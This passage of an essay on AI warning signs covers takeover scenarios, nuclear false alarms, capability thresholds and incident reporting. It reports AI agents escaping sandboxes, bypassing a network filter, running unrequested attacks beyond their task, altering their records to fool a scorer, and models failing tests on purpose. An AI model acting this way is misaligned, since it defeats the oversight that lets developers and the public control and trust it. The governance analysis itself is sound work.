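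- several could do so separately over a longer period.

Carlsmith thinks people should try to prevent a takeover by a single AI system by making sure that no system becomes much more powerful than everything that could oppose it. A takeover by several systems is harder to avoid, because people may need powerful AI systems to restrain others, and the restrainers could join in. How much warning people would get also depends on timing. If systems escaped one at a time, six months apart, people could notice the first and prepare for the next. If they all acted in the same week, an early failure would leave people little time to prepare.

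A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay raised an objection that deserves more attention: a takeover would also be the AI system's first attempt. It could not rehearse on a real world full of people trying to stop it, so the same surprises that destroy space probes might ruin its plan. This makes a visible failure more likely than the 90 per cent threshold suggests, at least for systems that are only slightly more capable than people. However, people may have to win more than once. If five systems each had an independent 30 per cent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one would succeed is

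1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83 per cent.

That figure holds only if people learn nothing from the failures. If the first failed attempt led them to stop building such systems, the risk would stay at 30 per cent. The value of a warning therefore depends on what people do in the time it gives them, even when they could not survive the disaster itself.

### False alarms of nuclear war

People can't learn to prevent full-scale nuclear war through trial and error, but the Cold War still produced near misses. In November 1979, American warning computers showed a large Soviet missile attack. The military began preparing a response, and fighter aircraft took off. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. Data from a simulated attack had got into the live system.

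In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched several missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved far more missiles. He was right. Sunlight reflected from clouds had apparently triggered the alarm.

Both were precursor events. Each started a chain of events that could have ended in nuclear war, but people stopped it at one of the remaining safeguards. So there can be warnings even of a disaster that would leave no second chance, if several things have to go wrong before it happens. The same could be true of AI. An agent that escapes a sandbox still has to gain resources, avoid detection and defeat people who try to stop it, and it could fail at any of these stages.

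But a near miss provides much more information about the safeguards that failed than about the one that held. As with the shuttle's 24 safe flights, a run of good outcomes is weak evidence of how large the risk is. Twenty serious false alarms would probably all end peacefully whether each had a 1 in 100 or a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a war.

Secrecy further limited what people could learn. The American alarm soon became public, and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to President Carter about it. The military later moved its testing to a separate site so that simulated attacks could not reach the live system. This fixed one fault, but in 1980 a defective computer chip caused more false alarms. The Soviet government kept the 1983 alarm secret, and the public learned of it only after the Soviet Union collapsed. American officials therefore could not consider it when judging how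 dangerous the confrontation had become, and outside engineers could not check whether other warning systems had similar weaknesses.

In the nuclear cases, each government had military reasons to hide its weaknesses, and AI companies have commercial and legal reasons to hide theirs. A company that finds a dangerous failure in a private test may fix it without telling competitors whose models could fail in the same way. An AI system might also try to mislead the people testing it. Officers who checked a false nuclear alarm against other instruments did not face this problem, because the satellites and computers had no aims.

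## Warning indicators designed in advance

A dangerous AI system might cause a disaster without causing a smaller accident first, or the smaller accident might come too late for people to stop the system. Some researchers have therefore tried to choose warning indicators in advance, such as test results or technical advances, so that people can act before harm occurs. AI companies have also specified levels of ability at which they will add safeguards or stop. There is now a real case to study, because OpenAI declared in September 2026 that a model had reached the company's highest level for cyberattacks.

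### Canaries

Coal miners once took canaries underground because bad air harmed the birds before it harmed people. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) propose a way to find similar early warning signs for AI. Experts first list the advances that could lead to something of concern, such as AI that can swing an election. They then draw a map with an arrow from each advance to the others it would make possible. The canaries are the advances that would make many others possible, and those that must happen before something important can.

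Suppose experts list five advances, A through E. If A would make B, C and D possible, A is a canary because so much follows from it. If E is the last step before the event and can only follow D, D is a canary too. Someone with limited time could watch A and D and mostly ignore B and C.

Cremer and Whittlestone want experts to answer only questions that draw on their own experience. A machine learning researcher may have little idea when human-level AI will arrive but knows what today's methods fail at. For election manipulation, they would interview people who run online political campaigns. In their example, voters stop talking to a social media bot once they realise it is a bot, so the warning sign is better language ability. That was a reasonable choice in early 2021. Chatbots now converse fluently, and Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that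 AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations.

The method is harder to apply to a vaguer event such as human-level AI. Cremer and Whittlestone interviewed 25 experts but drew the map themselves, so it is only an illustration. One of its three canaries is the ability to represent the parts of an input separately and recombine them, which they thought would make grammar and mathematical reasoning possible. AI models have since become good at both, but researchers still disagree about how far the models represent things in this way, so this canary is not much use as an indicator.

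*The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* (2020) summarises an earlier list of warning signs by the computer scientist Oren Etzioni: AI that formulates its own learning problems, fully autonomous driving, and conversation systems that can answer complex questions. Millions of people now ask chatbots complex questions, but nobody had agreed beforehand what to do when that became possible.

Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that other advances may follow a canary too quickly for people to prepare. A good map could also speed up AI progress by showing researchers what to work on. Cremer and Whittlestone would rather watch some canaries that turn out not to matter than miss one that does. This is sensible if people respond to canaries only by paying closer attention, but it would be harder to defend if every canary led to a pause.

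### Questions that would change people's minds

People can agree about how fast AI is progressing and still disagree about how dangerous it is. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a study from April and May 2023 in which the Forecasting Research Institute looked for signs that would narrow the disagreement between two such groups.

The study had 22 participants. The 11 who were worried about AI gave a median 25 per cent chance that it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median among the 11 sceptics was 0.1 per cent. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events.

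Over eight weeks, the participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change people's minds about the risk, usually by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four others. They estimated how likely each event was, and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. These forecasts have to fit together:

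P(catastrophe) = P(event) × P(catastrophe if the event happens) + P(no event) × P(catastrophe if it does not).

In one example from the study, Alice thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe and a 35 per cent chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If seeing this would raise her estimate of catastrophe to 28 per cent, not seeing it by 2030 must lower her estimate to about 15.7 per cent, since 0.35 × 28 + 0.65 × 15.7 ≈ 20. Anyone who would take a warning sign seriously should therefore be somewhat reassured when it does not appear.

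The median answers to four of the questions were:

| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event (worried / sceptics) | Worried group's risk estimate if it happens / does not | Sceptics' risk estimate if it happens / does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find a model that can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.1% |
| AI causes two disasters, the second deadlier than the first | 5% / 0.25% | 17% / 23% | 1.3% / 0.1% |
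| Respected alignment researchers change their minds about the risk | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Superforecasters change their minds about the risk | 30% / 5% | 28% / 17% | 1% / 0.02% |

The first question, about autonomous replication, was among the best at narrowing the disagreement. A positive finding would raise the sceptics' median tenfold but hardly change the worried group's, so the two would still be 25-fold apart. Rosenberg and colleagues also calculated that learning the answer, positive or negative, would on average narrow the gap between a typical worried participant and a typical sceptic from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by about 5 per cent.

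The effect is small partly because a sceptic whose estimate is 0.1 per cent cannot consistently expect more than a 1 in 10 chance of ending up above 1 per cent. A greater chance would by itself put the current estimate above 0.1 per cent. The Hugging Face attack does not settle the question either, because the agents did not try to avoid being shut down.

The question about two disasters is the closest to a warning shot in the ordinary sense. In the ten-minute forecasts, the worried group's median rose from 23 to 37 per cent if the disasters happened, but in the longer forecasts it fell to 17 per cent. This reversal may mean little, because the group was small and the researchers made the question more precise between the two sets of forecasts. But participants who thought for longer may have given more weight to how people would respond to the disasters.

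Both groups would learn a lot if people they trust changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is most likely because participants expected their peers to change their minds only in response to surprising new evidence. This is awkward for anyone designing indicators, because such a change is a sign about people rather than AI.

One reader of *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, argued that a complicated argument is probably weak if it cannot persuade people with good forecasting records. This is a fair challenge to the worried group, but those records are based mostly on political forecasts that look no more than two years ahead. In an earlier tournament by the same institute, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and AI experts expected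 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in 2025.

### OpenAI's Critical level and GPT-6 Astra

A capability threshold is a level of measured ability at which a developer has said in advance that it will add safeguards or stop. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two threshold levels, High and Critical.

Under the version OpenAI published in 2025, a High model needed adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needed them during development. A model was Critical for cybersecurity if, roughly, it could either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems without human help, given only a general goal. OpenAI also said it would halt further development at that level until it had specified what safeguards would be adequate.

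OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), an earlier OpenAI safety report, and coverage by Reuters, Axios and AFP give the following sequence for 2026:

- On 5 February, OpenAI treated a model as High for cybersecurity at launch for the first time, as a precaution.
- On 7 August, it said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra was Critical. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls.
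- On 18 August, it announced that it had paused some training for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.
- On 1 September, it declared Astra Critical and said that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities.
- On 3 September, it began releasing a version that refuses advanced cyber requests.

The threshold seems to have made a difference. OpenAI tightened its controls when it could no longer rule out the danger, three weeks before it declared that Astra had reached the Critical level. But OpenAI did not withhold the model, and a release began two days after the declaration. The framework allowed a release if the safeguards were good enough, and OpenAI itself judged whether they were. It was also changing the rules at the time. Axios reported in August that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face attack.

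The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model completed an unrequested simulated attack on targets outside its task in 29 per cent of runs, compared with 6 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures suggest that much depends on the filters working, though they do not measure how often the released version would behave this way.

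The cyber threshold measures what a model can do, whereas the institute's result also concerns what the model tends to do. Reuters reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A company whose thresholds cover only ability could miss this kind of problem.

Thresholds also have to leave enough time to prepare. If a dangerous ability lies at level D, an ability doubles every d months, and safeguards take L months to build, then work on them has to start at

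D / 2^(L/d).

If an ability doubles every four months and safeguards take eight months, the threshold should be at a quarter of the dangerous level. If the ability doubles every three months, the threshold should be at about a sixth. OpenAI went from its first High model to its first Critical one in about seven months, so a company that waited until High to start an eight-month project would have finished too late.

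### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic once promised to pause development if it could not make its models adequately safe. It dropped that promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new policy relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

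A reasonable argument for the change is that if one company stops and its rivals don't, the world may get the same dangerous abilities slightly later from a less careful developer. But competitors are most likely to be close behind when everyone is racing, which is also when a pause would be most useful, so a promise that lapses then is much weaker than it sounds. Anthropic also decides for itself how large its lead is. OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly let the company adjust its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

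Six months after removing the pledge, Anthropic paused some work anyway. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and stopped using its riskier training environments for several weeks. Its models had broken into real organisations during tests. So a company can pause without having promised to, at least after an embarrassing accident, but the pledge was meant to bring about a pause before an accident happened.

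### Tests that run out of hard tasks

METR, one of the groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack, tracks the time horizon of AI models, which is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would take. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for the later Claude Opus 4.5, though a correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR reported only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, because it considers measurements above that unreliable with its current tasks.

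A test needs many tasks near the level it is meant to measure. If it has only five tasks longer than 16 hours and a model completes three, the model's true success rate on such tasks could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. For each longer task METR adds, somebody has to write it and find out how long it takes a skilled person. If time horizons double every four months, a test that reaches 16 hours today will need 128-hour tasks a year from now, each taking more than three working weeks.

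A developer usually shows that a model is below a threshold by showing that it fails a test a dangerous model would pass. Once models pass every available test, the developer can no longer use them to rule out the danger. It then has to treat the threshold as crossed, as OpenAI did with the first model it rated High, or rely on the opinion of its own staff, who may be under pressure to release. Evaluation awareness makes staff opinion less reliable, because a model that recognises a test may fail it on purpose.

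### Outside auditors

OpenAI and Anthropic each judge their own models against thresholds they set themselves. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) compare this to companies "checking their own homework". They propose independent auditors with access to confidential information, including training records, staff interviews and models a company uses only internally. An audit finding would lapse once its assumptions no longer held, and a new release or a serious incident would lead to a fresh review.

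Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. The best AI audits today reach only the first, where auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any serious deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues say neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. For now, an auditor could more reliably help an honest company find its mistakes than detect deliberate deception.

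An outsider with the right to see OpenAI's security alerts could have questioned the company's decision of 27 June to let the test continue. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same, according to ANI. How useful these evaluators are will depend largely on whether a company can remove one whose findings it dislikes. Brundage and colleagues want rules against shopping around for a friendly auditor, and alternatives to having companies pay their own auditors.

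### What AI companies must report

Auditors can look for problems, but regulators also need to hear about them when they happen. The table compares the main AI rules with older American ones, which Ortega reviews.

| Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Do near misses count? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants, to the NRC | 1 to 24 hours, depending on severity | Yes |
| Aircraft operators, to the NTSB | Immediately | Yes, for listed events |
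| Gene-splicing laboratories, to the NIH | 24 hours | Yes, if an organism escapes containment |
| Developers of the most powerful AI models, to California | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Mostly no |
| Large developers of such models, to New York, from January 2027 | 72 hours | Mostly no |
| Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code suggests 2 to 15 days | Mostly no |
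| OpenAI, to the public, by its own choice | None | Yes, if OpenAI decides to include them |

The older rules cover events that hurt nobody. In 2024 a nuclear plant in Connecticut had to report that a secondary containment structure had not worked for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown. An airline has to report a fire in flight even if the aircraft lands safely. Pilots can also report smaller mistakes confidentially through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. If the NRC had required reports only after core damage, it would have received none of the 165 reports it got in 2024, because no American reactor core was damaged that year.

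California's law lists four kinds of "critical safety incident", and three require actual harm: theft or alteration of a model that causes death or injury, loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth comes closer to covering near misses. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, unless the deception happens during a test the developer set up to provoke it.

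The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so it would have to fit the fourth category, which concerns deceiving the developer. A company's lawyers could argue that the agents that altered their records were deceiving an automated scorer, not the developer. The escapes in May and June would be even harder to fit. New York's law largely follows California's but sets a shorter reporting deadline. The EU's AI Act also defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, although the voluntary code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, with a five-day reporting deadline.

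OpenAI's disclosures are broader than any of these laws require. According to Press Trust of India, OpenAI reported that on 20 September an agent in training got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI published this within about five days. A regulator would want to know about small events like this one, but outsiders cannot tell how many others OpenAI left out. A company also has less reason to volunteer such reports if its competitors stay silent and look safer.

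### Defining an incident beforehand

A law that covers near misses has to define them. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has a widely used definition that includes any event that "could plausibly lead to" serious harm. Ortega thinks this leaves too much to the judgement of whoever is on duty. If an AI company learns that somebody is using its model to attack a water plant's computers, the staff may not know enough about water systems to judge whether serious harm could plausibly follow.

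Under Ortega's proposal, a company would write a "national security case" before releasing one of the most capable models. In it, the company would argue that the model does not pose an unacceptable danger and break that conclusion down into specific claims, each with evidence. For example, it might claim that the model cannot help someone without cybersecurity training attack an electricity substation. Any event that weakened a claim would count as an incident, even if it did no harm, and the company would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. The agency could investigate the cause and order every relevant developer to fix the same weakness.

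Suppose OpenAI had claimed in such a document that agents in its sandboxes could not reach the internet. An internal team saw agents doing so around 26 May, so a report would have been due a day later, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody at OpenAI would have needed to judge whether the escape was important, a judgment the company got wrong. But the rule would help only if the team that saw the escape knew about the claim.

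The proposal as written would not have applied, because it covers only publicly released models and most of the agents ran on models that had not been publicly released. Ortega notes that companies could write similar documents for internal use.

Ortega also recognises that companies would have a reason to make as few claims as possible, and suggests that the agency review each document and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Broad claims bring back some of the vagueness the proposal is meant to remove, because people can disagree about whether one successful attack makes a risk unacceptable. It might be better for the agency to write a standard list of specific claims that every company has to address.

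### Agreeing on a response before the event

A report is only useful if somebody acts on it. OpenAI's new rule for severe monitoring alerts is a response agreed in advance, but only within one company. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of MIRI want something similar for the world. They think the current course of AI development will probably end in catastrophe. They would prefer governments to build an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technical means to halt the most dangerous AI development, before agreeing on whether to use it.

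It is sensible to separate the decision to build an off switch for AI development from the decision to use it. A government that doubts the danger today could still want to be able to stop development later, just as a city builds a fire station without expecting a particular fire. Without that preparation, governments that want a halt after a disaster might find that nobody knows who has the necessary computer chips or how to check that they are idle. Barnett and Scher admit that the off switch would be difficult to build and is not a complete strategy. They leave the emergency response plan as an open research question.

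Some governments may also resist building warning indicators because they expect other countries to exploit them. A country behind in AI might fear that the leaders will freeze their advantage, while the leaders might fear that rivals will cheat. These objections are about power rather than evidence, so improving the indicators would not resolve them.

False alarms are another problem. Suppose that 1 model in 100 is dangerous, and that a test raises the alarm for 90 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of safe ones. The share of alarms that are real is

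(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 8 per cent.

An 8 per cent chance that a model is dangerous easily justifies a two-week pause and a closer look, but it would be a poor reason to shut down an industry permanently. After a dozen false alarms, people would probably stop obeying the rule. The first response to a noisy indicator should therefore cause little disruption and be easy to reverse, with stronger steps if further tests confirm the danger.

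Someone who would act only after an AI system had taken control of a data centre may by then have little chance to respond. Earlier signs are nearly always more ambiguous, so people who want time to act have to accept some false alarms.

Any agreement also needs to specify who can end the response and on what grounds. NASA's launch constraint on the shuttle's boosters achieved nothing because the manager who imposed it could waive it before every flight. When OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026, it said it would resume only when it was confident additional safeguards were in place, the Associated Press reported. It could instead have named a test that the safeguards had to pass and asked somebody else to run it.
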